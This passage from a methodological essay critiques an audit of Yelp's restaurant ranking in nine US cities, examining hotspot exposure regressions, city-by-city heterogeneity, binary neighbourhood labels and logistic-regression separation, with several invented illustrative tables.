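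Neither correction can account for tests that the auditor ran but did not report. An auditor who tries five definitions of "disadvantaged" and presents only one has run five times as many tests as appear in the paper.

### When the average is the right answer

Pooled results are still useful because they can detect a small, uniform disparity that separate city analyses would miss. For example, if nine cities each have 30 labelled restaurants out of 300 and a gap of −0.02, the estimate in each city is 1.5 standard errors from zero, and a per-city analysis would produce nine null results. The pooled estimate is also −0.02, but its standard error is 0.0045, so it is significant by a wide margin.

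The average is also the right measure when the question is about a total. A regulator who wants to know whether a ranking takes customers away from disadvantaged areas on balance needs one number, in which gains in one place offset losses in another. But the regulator should choose the weights deliberately. If the concern is the typical labelled restaurant, all labelled restaurants should count equally, but a regression with fixed effects does not weight them equally.

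Prost and colleagues make a similar case for keeping the combined measure alongside the per-user one. Suppose a group of items is relevant mainly to people for whom the recommender works badly. Those items lose exposure even if the system treats both groups of items alike for every user, and only the combined measure detects this loss. For restaurants, the equivalent would be those in a neighbourhood whose customers rarely use the website, so the system has little data on what they like.

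Sachdeva and Fotheringham (2023), in *A Geographical Perspective on Simpson's Paradox*, ask which an analyst should believe when a single model and a set of local models disagree about the same map. For exposure, the answer depends on who is asking. A restaurant owner in the ninth city competes only with the other 299 restaurants there, so the gap that applies to her is −0.09.

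## Restaurant rankings on Yelp in nine US cities

Yelp is an American website where people review and search for local businesses. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, studied the software that filters its reviews and the way it ranks search results. They hypothesised that the ranking gives more exposure to restaurants in hotspots, where a city's restaurants cluster, than to restaurants elsewhere. They also hypothesised that hotspots tend to be in areas with less racial diversity, more education, higher incomes and less unemployment. They argue that if both hypotheses are true, Yelp is implicitly biased against people who live in other areas.

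The pooled regression gave a small positive hotspot effect, and the effect was also positive in every city. But the cities differ in who lives near the hotspots, and the pooled regression has no variable for that.

### Nine cities, thirty lists each

The researchers collected 127 cities from top-ten lists for tourism, wealth, education, diversity and crime published by outlets such as Forbes, CNBC and WalletHub. To shorten the list, they took its skyline, a term from database research for the options that no other option dominates. Where several cities met the same criteria, they kept the most populous, so they dropped Louisville in favour of Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. This process left ten cities.

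The ten cities don't quite fit the skyline method. In the paper's table, San Jose meets four of the five criteria, and six of the other cities meet only some of those same four, so a strict skyline would drop all six. It would also drop New Orleans, which Anchorage beats in the same way, and keep only San Jose, Anchorage and Corpus Christi. It is safer to treat the cities as a varied, hand-picked set whose results may not hold for the rest of the country.

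The researchers dropped a tenth city, Detroit, because searches there returned many restaurants from Canada, just across the river. This was unfortunate for a study of race and location because Detroit has a larger share of Black residents than any of the other nine cities.

For each city, a crawler entered the location on Yelp's homepage, retrieved the list of restaurants and saved their order without the paid placements. It did this at 11 a.m. and 7 p.m. for 15 days in March 2023, producing 30 rankings per city. Yelp limits the number of result pages, so the lists were short for cities of this size. They contained 271 different restaurants in Corpus Christi, 353 in San Francisco and 2,868 across all nine cities.

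Chicago has thousands of restaurants, but the crawler found 329, and the rest are missing from the data. Singhal and colleagues mention that fast-food chains were often missing, but argue that this cannot affect the results because users never see those restaurants in the ranking. That may be harmless for McDonald's, but if Yelp lists no restaurants from a neighbourhood, the regression omits that neighbourhood, even though getting no exposure is the worst treatment a ranking can give it.

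The researchers applied the standard log discount to each rank and averaged over the 30 rankings. Restaurants that appeared in only some lists got a zero for each list they were missing from, so the average reflects both how high a restaurant ranks and how often it appears. A restaurant that is 20th in half the lists and missing from the rest averages 0.114, slightly less than the 0.121 for one that is always 300th. Part of any hotspot advantage could therefore come from steadier listing rather than higher rank. For example, a restaurant that is 100th whenever it appears would gain about 0.025 by appearing in five more of the 30 lists.

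### What counts as a hotspot

The researchers looked up each restaurant's coordinates through Google and grouped them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense patches of points, using a distance of 200 metres. Since they also counted single restaurants as clusters, this amounts to linking any two restaurants within 200 metres and treating each connected group as one cluster. A cluster can therefore stretch far beyond 200 metres. In New Orleans, the histogram of cluster sizes extends to well over 100 restaurants, about as many as in a whole district.

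The researchers counted a cluster of six or more restaurants as a hotspot. The nine cities had 81 hotspots in total, including 13 in San Francisco, 12 in Chicago and only three in New Orleans. The researchers tried clustering distances from 100 metres to a kilometre and chose 200 metres because it gave the most distinct clusters on a map. They chose a minimum of six restaurants after checking which cluster sizes occurred in most of the cities. Both choices are sensible, but the paper does not report how the exposure results change with other values.

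More awkwardly, this definition counts only restaurants that Yelp listed, so a street with thirty good restaurants is not a hotspot if none of them appear in Yelp's results. If the ranking favours the city centre for some reason unrelated to restaurant density, more restaurants from the centre will make the list, which turns the centre into a hotspot, and they will also rank higher. The regression would then show a hotspot advantage even though density had no influence on the ranking. This would still be evidence that location matters, but it would do little to explain why. Using a list of restaurants from another source, such as a city's licensing records, would have avoided the problem.

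### The pooled result

The pooled regression predicts average exposure from whether a restaurant is in a hotspot, its star rating, its number of reviews and its number of amenities. The hotspot coefficient is 0.023 (p < 0.001). This much extra exposure would lift a restaurant from 100th place to 54th, or from 300th to 120th. Near the top of the list, where exposure falls steeply with rank, it would only move a restaurant from 10th to 8th.

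At ten results a page, going from 100th to 54th means moving from page ten to page six. Singhal and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to look only at the first few pages, so many of these gains may bring in hardly any customers. The paper doesn't report the share of top-ten places that went to hotspots, which would have been more informative.

The hotspot coefficient is large compared with the one for ratings, though. Among restaurants with equal numbers of reviews and amenities, one more star goes with 0.010 more exposure, and being in a hotspot goes with about as much extra exposure as 2.3 more stars. The coefficients for reviews and amenities are shown as 0.000 only because each measures the effect of a single review or amenity and is rounded to three decimals.

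The adjusted R² is 0.078. R² is the share of the variation in exposure that a regression explains, and the adjusted figure is slightly lower to account for the number of predictors. In a linear model, the four variables therefore leave more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Reviews and amenities account for most of the explained share. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) controlled only for stars, and the adjusted R² was 0.022 and the hotspot coefficient 0.027.

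### City by city

The researchers also tested the hotspot effect separately in each city. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors estimated from other figures in the appendix. The next three columns show whether restaurants in wealthy, highly educated or Black neighbourhoods were significantly more (+) or less (−) likely to be in a hotspot, with "n.s." for no significant difference at the 5% level. The last column gives the researchers' conclusion about their second hypothesis, which concerns who lives near hotspots.

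| City | Hotspot coefficient | Standard error | Wealthy | Educated | Black | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 0.039 | 0.010 | n.s. | + | + | Partial support |
| Chicago | 0.037 | 0.010 | + | + | − | Support |
| Anchorage | 0.033 | 0.010 | n.s. | + | + | Partial support |
| New York | 0.031 | 0.010 | + | no estimate | − | Partial support |
| Corpus Christi | 0.027 | 0.012 | n.s. | + | n.s. | No support |
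| Los Angeles | 0.027 | 0.010 | n.s. | + | n.s. | No support |
| San Jose | 0.027 | 0.010 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | No support |
| Seattle | 0.023 | 0.010 | − | n.s. | n.s. | No support |
| San Francisco | 0.021 | 0.009 | + | + | n.s. | Partial support |

The hotspot coefficient is positive and significant in all nine cities, so the pooled result is a fair summary on this point. If hotspots made no difference, the chance of all nine coefficients being positive would be 1 in 512.

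The coefficients range from 0.021 to 0.039, which looks like a substantial difference. From 100th place, the San Francisco figure would move a restaurant to 56th and the New Orleans figure to 38th. To tell whether the cities really differ, one needs the standard errors, which the appendix omits. They can mostly be worked out from the adjusted R², because in a regression with one predictor and n restaurants,

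$$t^2 = \frac{1 + (n-2)\,R^2_{\text{adj}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{adj}}}$$

where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error. For Chicago, n is 329 and the adjusted R² is 0.0401, so t is 3.8 and the standard error is 0.037 / 3.8, or about 0.010.

San Jose is an exception. Its adjusted R² implies a p-value of 0.022, but the appendix gives 0.005. The R² is identical to San Francisco's to five decimal places, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The standard error in the table is therefore calculated from the p-value rather than the R².

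Given these standard errors, sampling error alone could explain the differences between cities. It would produce a standard deviation of about 0.010 across the nine coefficients, and the observed standard deviation is 0.006. The Q statistic for heterogeneity is 3.0, far below the 15.5 needed for significance with nine cities. Even the gap between New Orleans and San Francisco, 0.018, is only 1.3 times its standard error. The data don't rule out real variation with a standard deviation of up to about 0.006, but they give no reason to say that Yelp favours hotspots more in New Orleans than in San Francisco.

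Neighbouring restaurants are not independent observations, so the true standard errors are probably larger. This applies most to New Orleans, whose coefficient, the largest of any city, depends on three hotspots. Larger standard errors would make the cities even harder to tell apart and would weaken the results for San Francisco, Corpus Christi and Seattle, whose p-values are between 0.020 and 0.025.

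The pooled regression and the city regressions are slightly different tests, though the paper describes them as the same. The city tables list only the hotspot variable, and in most cities the R² and p-value are consistent only if there were no other predictors. The city coefficients therefore include any advantage that hotspot restaurants get from better ratings or more reviews, which the pooled coefficient of 0.023 excludes. The precision-weighted average of the city coefficients is 0.029, close to the 0.027 in the 2023 version's pooled regression, which controls only for stars. The pooled regression does not appear to include city fixed effects, but the closeness of those two figures suggests that this made little difference.

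### Who lives near the hotspots

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a restaurant is in a hotspot. They ran it separately in each city with seven binary labels for the restaurant's zip code: white, Black, American Indian, Asian, highly educated, high unemployment and wealthy. A zip code gets a label if its figure for that characteristic is higher than the city's overall figure.

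Hotspots are more likely to be in wealthy areas in Chicago and less likely to be in them in Seattle, while no label is significant in San Jose. The researchers think San Jose differs from Chicago because its wealth, education and hotspots are all spread over much of the city. Their maps make this plausible, but the appendix omits San Jose's coefficients, so readers can't tell small effects from large, imprecise ones.

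Across the nine cities, the wealth label is positive in three, negative in one and not significant in five. The label for Black neighbourhoods is positive in Anchorage and New Orleans and negative in Chicago and New York. An auditor who averaged these signs would report that hotspots have no particular relationship with Black neighbourhoods, which would be wrong for four of the nine cities if the tables are right. Education is much more uniform, with a positive sign in six of the eight cities that have an estimate. (In New York every zip code in the data was above the city's average, so there was nothing to compare.)

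The pooled regression does not show any of this because it contains no demographic variables. The hotspot advantage is a uniform effect, but it could benefit different people in different cities, and a reader who looked only at the uniform effect would miss that. This is different from opposite gaps cancelling out in a published coefficient, since the researchers never ran a pooled regression of hotspots, or of exposure, on race or wealth.

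Multiple testing cannot explain the city results as a whole, but it does weaken some individual ones. Nine cities with seven labels make 63 tests, or 62 without the missing one. About three would be significant by chance, but 28 are, based on the p-values in the appendix and the statement about San Jose. San Francisco's wealth result (p = 0.049) and New York's result for Black neighbourhoods (p = 0.027) are not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. New York's wealth result (p = 0.018) remains significant after that correction, but not after the stricter Bonferroni correction.

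Nine of the 28 significant coefficients, including all four in Chicago, are larger than 13 in absolute value. Values this extreme are a typical symptom of quasi-complete separation, in which logistic regression breaks down, so their p-values are not reliable. New York and Seattle can be compared more safely. Their wealth coefficients are +2.2 and −2.1, and based on the reported p-values, the difference is at least 3.9 times its standard error. Unlike the hotspot advantage, the relationship between hotspots and wealth therefore probably differs between cities.

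These coefficients also compare zip codes with the same values on the other six labels. Seattle's −2.1 means that a restaurant in a wealthy area has about 87% lower odds of being in a hotspot than one in a less wealthy area that is similar in race, education and unemployment. Comparing wealthy and less wealthy areas without controlling for the other labels could give a different answer. The researchers say their map of Seattle shows the same pattern, which is some reassurance.

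### The missing third association

Singhal and colleagues conclude from Chicago's results that there would be bias against restaurants in less wealthy and less educated neighbourhoods. They reason that hotspots get more exposure and are in wealthy areas, so wealthy areas get more exposure. They did not test this conclusion directly, although they had the data to regress each restaurant's exposure on the census figures for its zip code.

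Two positive associations do not guarantee a third. Here is an invented city of 200 restaurants where both steps hold.

| | In a hotspot | Elsewhere | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy areas | 60, averaging 0.17 | 40, averaging 0.13 | 0.154 |
| Other areas | 30, averaging 0.20 | 70, averaging 0.16 | 0.172 |
| Mean exposure | 0.180 | 0.149 | |

The hotspot advantage is 0.031, about the same as in the real cities, and restaurants in wealthy areas are twice as likely to be in a hotspot. Yet they get less exposure. This could happen if less wealthy areas have more of the cheap and popular restaurants that people search for.

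The inference would be safe if the associations were very strong. If x, y and z are three variables and the correlations of x with y and of y with z are known, the correlation of x with z must lie between

$$r_{xy}\,r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

In Chicago, the correlation between hotspots and exposure is about 0.21. If the correlation between wealth and hotspots were 0.5, the correlation between wealth and exposure could be anywhere from −0.74 to +0.95. Only a correlation above 0.98 between wealth and hotspots would guarantee a positive correlation between wealth and exposure. The range is wide in every city because hotspots explain only 1% to 5% of the variation in exposure, though it is slightly narrower in New Orleans than in Chicago and wider in the other cities.

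Extreme cases like −0.74 are unlikely. The researchers' conclusion is a reasonable guess if wealth affects exposure mainly through hotspots, but the effect would then be small. Suppose hotspots contained 60% of the restaurants in Chicago's wealthy areas and 30% of those elsewhere. The expected gap between wealthy and other areas would be 0.3 × 0.037, or 0.011, which is equivalent to moving from 100th place to 73rd. The gap could reach the full 0.037 only if every restaurant in a wealthy area were in a hotspot and no other restaurant was.

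The city regressions also assign the same advantage to every hotspot in a city. Chicago has 12, and restaurants in a hotspot on the city's poorer South Side may get no advantage while those downtown get twice the average advantage. Comparing hotspots within a city is probably the most important comparison for somebody worried about particular neighbourhoods, and the data for it exist. It would take an interaction term between the hotspot variable and the neighbourhood labels, or a list of the 81 hotspots with the mean exposure of each.

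### What the controls remove

The researchers expect hotspots to benefit from a feedback loop. Tourists and other visitors fill the restaurants there and leave more reviews, often positive ones, which gives the restaurants more exposure in the ranking. If the advantage arises this way, a regression that holds review counts and star ratings constant removes part of the effect they want to measure.

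The uncontrolled average of 0.029 is therefore closer to the whole disadvantage of being outside a hotspot, and 0.023 is the part that remains when reviews, stars and amenities are equal. A restaurant owner deciding where to open would want the first figure. The second is more useful for checking whether Yelp's software uses location as a signal, since a ranking based only on reviews and ratings should give a value near zero.

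The controls reduce the coefficient by only about a fifth. Reviews may explain only a small part of the hotspot advantage, or the regression may adjust for them badly. The regression assumes that each extra review adds the same amount of exposure whether a restaurant has ten reviews or 5,000, which is unlikely. If the assumption is wrong, some of the 0.023 could still come from popularity. The researchers also wanted to control for recent reviews, which may affect a ranking more than old ones, but they couldn't collect them because Yelp blocked their crawler, sometimes for a week.

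Star ratings can also reflect prejudice. Bui and Moy (2025), in *Detroit restaurants identified as 'Black-owned' on Yelp saw a slight drop*, report that the "Black-owned" tag Yelp introduced in 2020 made restaurants in Detroit more visible but lowered their ratings. Reviewers who showed they knew a restaurant was Black-owned gave 3.03 stars on average. The Next Web's *No surprise here* (2015) describes an earlier study of over 7,000 reviews from two Brooklyn neighbourhoods, in which researchers at City University of New York found more negative language about the traditionally Black neighbourhood.

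If reviewers mark down restaurants in Black neighbourhoods out of prejudice, a regression that controls for star ratings treats the lower ratings as lower quality. The direct effect on Yelp exposure seems modest, though. At 0.010 per star, a restaurant that loses half a star to prejudice loses 0.005 in exposure. It may lose more indirectly, because people who see a low rating are less likely to visit and write a review.

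### Verdicts that do not match the tables

The final paper reports full or partial support for its second hypothesis in Chicago, Anchorage, New Orleans, San Francisco and New York, and none in the other four cities. Some of these findings are hard to reconcile with the appendix.

In Los Angeles, hotspots are in highly educated areas with low unemployment, as the hypothesis predicts, yet the verdict is "reject". The p-value for unemployment is 0.007, but the table omits the asterisks for significance and the text does not mention the result. Anchorage has the same two results, but its verdict is partial support. In New Orleans, hotspots are in areas with more education but high unemployment, and the researchers describe them as diverse. The last two findings contradict the hypothesis, yet the verdict is again partial support. The researchers also place Anchorage's hotspots in wealthy neighbourhoods,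 although the p-value for wealth is 0.595.

The likely explanation is that the 2023 version had a different hypothesis, which predicted hotspots in *more* diverse and *less* educated areas with high wealth and low unemployment. It makes sense to reject that hypothesis in Los Angeles and Corpus Christi, where the hotspots are in educated areas, and to find partial support for it in New Orleans, where they are in diverse ones. The final paper reverses the predictions about diversity and education but has the same verdict for every city, and nobody seems to have rechecked the verdicts. The 2023 wording may have been a slip, since that version's abstract already describes the worst bias as occurring where hotspots are in less diverse, richer and more educated areas.

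The final paper does correct another inconsistency in the 2023 version, which says that Chicago's hotspots are usually in white-dominated neighbourhoods, although its own table has a large negative coefficient for white neighbourhoods. The final paper describes the hotspot neighbourhoods only as educated and wealthy.

Two broader claims in the final paper depend on these verdicts. The first is that cities supporting the hypothesis tend to have a smaller white share of the population than the country as a whole. But San Jose, which doesn't support it, has a smaller white share (32%) than Chicago (42.4%), which does. The second is that disparities are "more severe" in cities whose hotspots are in less diverse, richer or more educated areas. The hotspot coefficient averages 0.032 in the five cities with at least partial support and 0.026 in the other four, a difference smaller than its standard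 error of 0.007. San Francisco, where hotspots are in wealthy, educated areas, has the smallest coefficient. "Severe" seems to refer to who benefits from the hotspot advantage rather than to its size.

### Could the advantage be relevance?

A hotspot advantage is not necessarily unfair. Someone who searches Yelp for restaurants in Chicago has not said which part of the city they are in. Many such people are visitors, and a restaurant in a busy central district suits them because it is easy to reach and there are others next door if it is full. Restaurants in such districts may also be better on average, because they have to pay high rents and survive next to strong competitors. On this view, relevance is the merit that exposure should be based on, and Yelp is ranking restaurants appropriately.

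Yelp's descriptions of its search fit this reading, though they are older than the audit. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a post on the company's engineering blog, Heath V. (2015) groups the many features used in its business search into distance, quality and relevance. In *Moving Yelp's Core Business Search to Elasticsearch*, Dangat (2017) says that the older ranking system relied mostly on features of the business, such as its reviews, name and opening hours. If distance affects the ranking, and the software measures it from the middle of the city when a user names only the city, central restaurants will have an advantage even if the software doesn't consider who lives there. Singhal and colleagues don't report a response from Yelp.

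The audit cannot rule out distance or quality as explanations for the hotspot coefficient, because it has no measure of distance and no independent measure of quality. Its controls for stars and reviews provide some evidence against a pure quality explanation, but they do not address distance. Adding each restaurant's distance from the city centre to the regression would be an easy check. If the hotspot coefficient then fell to zero, the case for bias against less crowded areas as such would be much weaker.

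A ranking that suits most people searching a whole city can still harm others by repeatedly sending the searchers' money to the same few districts. The researchers' worry about a feedback loop therefore applies even if each list is useful. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much business comes from city-wide searches. Residents who search near home get a different list, perhaps full of local restaurants, but the crawler never ran such searches. Running the same crawl from addresses in rich and poor neighbourhoods would show whether the hotspot advantage persists in searches near home.

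## What yes-or-no neighbourhood labels did to the Yelp results

The Yelp audit's findings about who lives near restaurant hotspots all depend on seven binary neighbourhood labels. Singhal and colleagues had census percentages for every zip code but converted each percentage to a 0 or a 1 before running the regressions. This conversion produced some of the strangest numbers in the paper.

### Making the labels

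Each label depends on the citywide figure, which the researchers took from the Census Bureau's QuickFacts website. A "white neighbourhood" is therefore at least 42.4% white in Chicago but at least 32% white in San Jose, so an area that is 35% white has the label in San Jose but not in Chicago.

They say they used yes-or-no labels because the percentages in most cities are close together across zip codes, so a model has trouble telling them apart. They add that analysts often use binary variables when a relationship is not linear. They chose a separate threshold for each city over the national figure of 75.5% white because each regression compares zip codes within one city.

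The last reason is the best, since restaurants on a Chicago list compete with other restaurants in Chicago. The first reason is an argument against the labels. They make zip codes that are 42% and 43% white as different as two zip codes can be, which does not help the model tell them apart, and they treat 43% and 90% as identical.

A straight line fits a curved relationship poorly, but a yes-or-no label replaces the line with a single step, which may fit no better. Singhal and colleagues suspect that many of Chicago's white and Black neighbourhoods are far from the tourist areas, which would put the hotspots in more mixed neighbourhoods. Here is an invented city of that kind, with the same number of restaurants in each of four zip codes.

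| White share of residents | Restaurants in a hotspot |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% |

The answer depends on the threshold, and all three of these appear in the paper.

| Threshold for "white" | Hotspot share, white areas | Hotspot share, other areas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (San Jose) | 40% | 10% | +30 points |
| 42.4% (Chicago) | 35% | 30% | +5 points |
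| 75.5% (national) | 10% | 40% | −30 points |

The 2023 version of the audit by Singhal and colleagues gives a different threshold for Chicago (45.3%) than the final paper, but all seven Chicago coefficients match to three decimals. This could happen if the new threshold didn't change the label of any zip code in the data. The researchers may instead have updated the text without rerunning the regression. It is unclear from either version which happened.

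Yes-or-no labels lose information even when the relationship is a straight line. If the percentages follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median keeps about 64% of the information, so an auditor needs over 50% more data for the same precision. If only one zip code in ten gets the label, 34% of the information remains.

Yes-or-no labels also make poor control variables. Zip codes with median incomes of $35,000 and $70,000 may both count as "not wealthy". If a city's Black neighbourhoods are mostly near the lower figure, the coefficient for Black neighbourhoods will include part of the effect of income, even though the regression supposedly holds wealth constant.

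The labels also describe mixed areas poorly. In a city that is 42% white and 29% Black, a zip code that is 45% white and 35% Black gets both labels, while one that is 40% white and 25% Black gets neither. The researchers call New Orleans's hotspot areas diverse because the white and Black labels both have positive coefficients. Both coefficients could also be positive if some hotspots were in white areas and others in Black ones, with no mixed areas.

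### No label for Hispanic neighbourhoods

None of the seven labels is for Hispanic residents. The census records Hispanic origin separately from race, so it also counts Hispanic people as white or another race. A zip code where nearly everyone is Hispanic can therefore be labelled a "white neighbourhood" in this data.

This matters most in Corpus Christi. Hotspots there are less likely to be in zip codes with the American Indian or Asian label, which the researchers attribute to the city's large Hispanic population. Their regression cannot test that explanation or show whether Hispanic neighbourhoods are near the hotspots or far from them.

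The researchers dropped a Native Hawaiian variable because the racial shares would otherwise add up to 100% and would not be independent. That is a sound reason for leaving one group out of a complete set of percentages, but it doesn't apply to 0/1 labels, which don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Odds in the millions

Logistic regression works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e to the power b. These are Chicago's results, with the last column worked out from the coefficients.

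| Label | Coefficient | Reported p-value | Odds of being in a hotspot |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −16.485 | 0.000 | divided by 14 million |
| Black | −16.287 | 0.000 | divided by 12 million |
| American Indian | −0.142 | 0.820 | multiplied by 0.87 |
| Asian | −0.457 | 0.446 | multiplied by 0.63 |
| Highly educated | +14.957 | 0.000 | multiplied by 3.1 million |
| High unemployment | −0.600 | 0.407 | multiplied by 0.55 |
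| Wealthy | +15.706 | 0.000 | multiplied by 6.6 million |

A sample of 329 restaurants is too small to measure odds of millions to one. The likely explanation is separation, which *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) describes as occurring when some combination of the predictors perfectly predicts at least one outcome. Separation is complete if the combination sorts every case correctly and quasi-complete if some cases lie undecided on the boundary. The paper's example is a survey about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it, while some of the others had and some hadn't. The coefficient for paying the fee was 15.98, an odds ratio of 8.7 million.

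The Yelp paper's appendix has no tables of raw counts, so separation in Chicago is an inference from the coefficients, though a fairly safe one. Corpus Christi has three coefficients of the same kind, and Los Angeles and San Francisco have one each.

### How a coefficient becomes infinite

Suppose a city has 300 restaurants in 15 zip codes, 20 in each. Ten zip codes are highly educated, and five of those ten contain a hotspot with 18 restaurants. The five less educated zip codes have no hotspots.

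| | In a hotspot | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educated areas | 90 | 110 |
| Less educated areas | 0 | 100 |

With a single label x, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x$$

where p is the chance of being in a hotspot. In the educated areas, the odds are 90/110 and their logarithm is −0.2. In the less educated areas the odds are 0/100, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The coefficient b is the difference between the two, so it is infinite.

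Software cannot report that. It starts from a guess and keeps adjusting a and b to raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is zero when the model fits the data perfectly. Lowering a always improves the fit for the 100 restaurants in less educated areas, and b rises by the same amount to keep the educated areas at −0.2.

| a | b | Predicted hotspot share, less educated areas | Log-likelihood of those 100 restaurants |
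|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 12% | −12.7 |
| −5 | 4.8 | 0.7% | −0.67 |
| −10 | 9.8 | 0.005% | −0.005 |
| −15 | 14.8 | 0.00003% | −0.00003 |

Eventually the improvement falls below a preset tolerance and the program stops, perhaps at a coefficient of 14.8, which is an odds ratio of 2.7 million. A program with a stricter tolerance would print a larger number. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes that estimates from separated data can vary considerably between programs for this reason.

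The absence of hotspots among a hundred restaurants is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the label varies only between zip codes and only five zip codes are less educated. If the five hotspots had been placed at random in five different zip codes, they would have missed all the less educated ones 8% of the time. With three hotspots, as in New Orleans, this would have happened 26% of the time.

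Any of the seven labels could separate the outcomes by chance, and so could a combination of them. There are 128 possible combinations, far more than the number of zip codes in most cities. A Stata help page, *completely determined in logistic regression*, gives an example with five rows of data and two 0/1 predictors. Neither predictor separates the outcomes alone, but the one row where both are 0 has an outcome of 0. This produces a coefficient of 18.26 with a p-value of 0.000, even though the overall test of the two predictors gives a p-value of 0.55. Chicago has four giant coefficients at once, which suggests that a combination of labels is responsible there too.

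### Why the p-values are zero

Separation usually produces very large p-values. In the lake survey, the fee's coefficient has a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. The textbook *Regression and other stories* gives a similar example from a 1964 American election poll in which no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. The coefficient for Black respondents is −16.83, with a standard error of 420. The standard error appears to grow faster than the coefficient, as *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) explains for a related model, so even overwhelming evidence can look insignificant. In the invented city, the ordinary standard error would be about 181 and the p-value 0.93.

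The Yelp tables show the opposite, probably because of how the researchers grouped restaurants by zip code. They say they did this because restaurants in one zip code share its demographics. In the 2023 version, they add that grouping stops any one zip code from influencing the overall results. If, as seems likely, they used ordinary clustered standard errors, the first reason is a good one, but the second is mistaken because clustering changes only the standard errors, not the coefficients.

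MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models*, give the usual formula for these errors. Applied to the less educated areas of the invented city, and leaving out a small correction, it becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum_g (n_g\,p_0)^2}{\big(N_0\,p_0(1-p_0)\big)^2} \approx \frac{\sum_g n_g^2}{N_0^2}$$

Here n is the number of restaurants in zip code g, N₀ is the total of 100, and p₀ is the predicted hotspot share. The top of the fraction adds up the model's prediction errors in each zip code, and the bottom measures how much information the data contain. As p₀ approaches zero, both shrink at the same rate, so p₀ cancels out. With five zip codes of 20 restaurants each, the standard error is the square root of 0.2, or 0.45.

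Adding the uncertainty from the educated areas and the small correction brings the standard error of b to about 0.75. The coefficient of 14.8 is nearly 20 standard errors from zero, so the program prints a p-value of 0.000. If it ran for longer, b would grow while its standard error stayed the same, and the p-value would be even smaller.

Even with only one less educated zip code, the standard error would be about 1.2, and b would still be about 12 standard errors from zero. The auditor would have found only that this zip code has no hotspot, which is also true of half of the other zip codes in the city.

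*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that, even without separation, clustered errors produce too many false positives when only a few clusters have a 0/1 characteristic, or when only a few lack it. This is a concern in Anchorage, which has fewer than twenty populated zip codes but significant results for six of the seven labels. In New Orleans, the coefficient of 8.4 for Black neighbourhoods implies odds more than 4,000 times as high, based on three hotspots.

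Of the 28 significant results in the nine cities, 20 either have giant coefficients or come from Anchorage or New Orleans. These 20 include all six positive results for education, the most uniform demographic pattern in the audit. The pattern may well be real, since the researchers' maps show hotspots in educated areas in several cities, but the p-values add very little to that evidence.

Separation also changes what the other coefficients mean. If the education label alone separates the data in San Francisco, as its coefficient of 13.2 suggests, the less educated zip codes have almost no effect on the other coefficients. The city's wealth result then compares wealthy and less wealthy areas only within its educated zip codes.

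Cook, Niehaus and Zuhlke (2018), in *A warning on separation in multinomial logistic models*, found the same problem in a published study of fighters who defected from armed groups in Colombia. Many of the study's main results were artefacts of separation, and Cook and colleagues could not reproduce any of its conditional results with a method that accounts for separation. They say simple cross-tabulations would have revealed the problem. For the Yelp audit, the equivalent check would be a two-by-two table of counts for each label in each city.

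### New York's missing estimate

The "N/A" for education in New York's table is a different failure. The most likely reason is that every restaurant in the data has the label. The researchers' map fits this explanation because it shows hotspots scattered across highly educated areas. However, software can also drop a label because it duplicates the others.

The table lists "N/A" for education in New York. If every label was 1, Yelp's list of 348 New York restaurants would include none from any zip code with below-average education. The city's zip codes cannot all be above average, because its education figure is an average over its residents. The exclusion would therefore be a larger disparity than any coefficient in the paper.

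The original percentages would have preserved differences between neighbourhoods that the yes-or-no labels removed from the regression. Zip codes where 45% and 80% of adults have degrees get the same label because both are above the city's average.

### Where the boundaries run

The labels also depend on where the zip code boundaries are. Suppose four city blocks form a square, and each has the same number of residents and the same number of restaurants as the others. The two western blocks are 80% Black, and their restaurants have a mean exposure of 0.10. The two eastern blocks are 10% Black, and their restaurants have a mean exposure of 0.20. The city as a whole is 45% Black.

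If a boundary separates west from east, one zip code is labelled a Black neighbourhood and the other isn't, and the exposure gap between them is −0.10. If the boundary separates north from south, each zip code is 45% Black and has a mean exposure of 0.15. The regression then can't estimate a gap, because both zip codes are labelled Black neighbourhoods.

Results for areas can change with the boundaries and sizes chosen, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Zip codes are especially awkward because they exist to deliver mail, and one in a big city can contain tens of thousands of people. A hotspot can also straddle a border, so that restaurants on one side of the street count as being in a wealthy area and those on the other side don't.

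Smaller areas are usually less mixed. Weydemann, Sacharidis and Werthner (2019), in *Defining and Measuring Fairness in Location Recommendations*, divided Vienna into squares about 230 metres wide, which a person can cross on foot in five minutes. But census figures for small areas are less precise, and a grid has arbitrary boundaries too. An analysis is worth repeating with zip codes, census tracts and a shifted grid to see whether the result changes.

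Weydemann and colleagues also let places belong to several classes by degree. A square where 60% of venues serve food and 40% are shops counts as 0.6 food and 0.4 shopping. An auditor could treat residents in the same way. Suppose a zip code that is 90% white has a mean exposure of 0.20 and one that is 43% white has 0.10. The yes-or-no labels used for Chicago class both as white neighbourhoods, with a combined mean of 0.15. Weighting each zip code by its white share gives 0.168, and weighting by the share of other residents gives 0.115, which makes the difference visible again.

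### Residents, owners and missing labels

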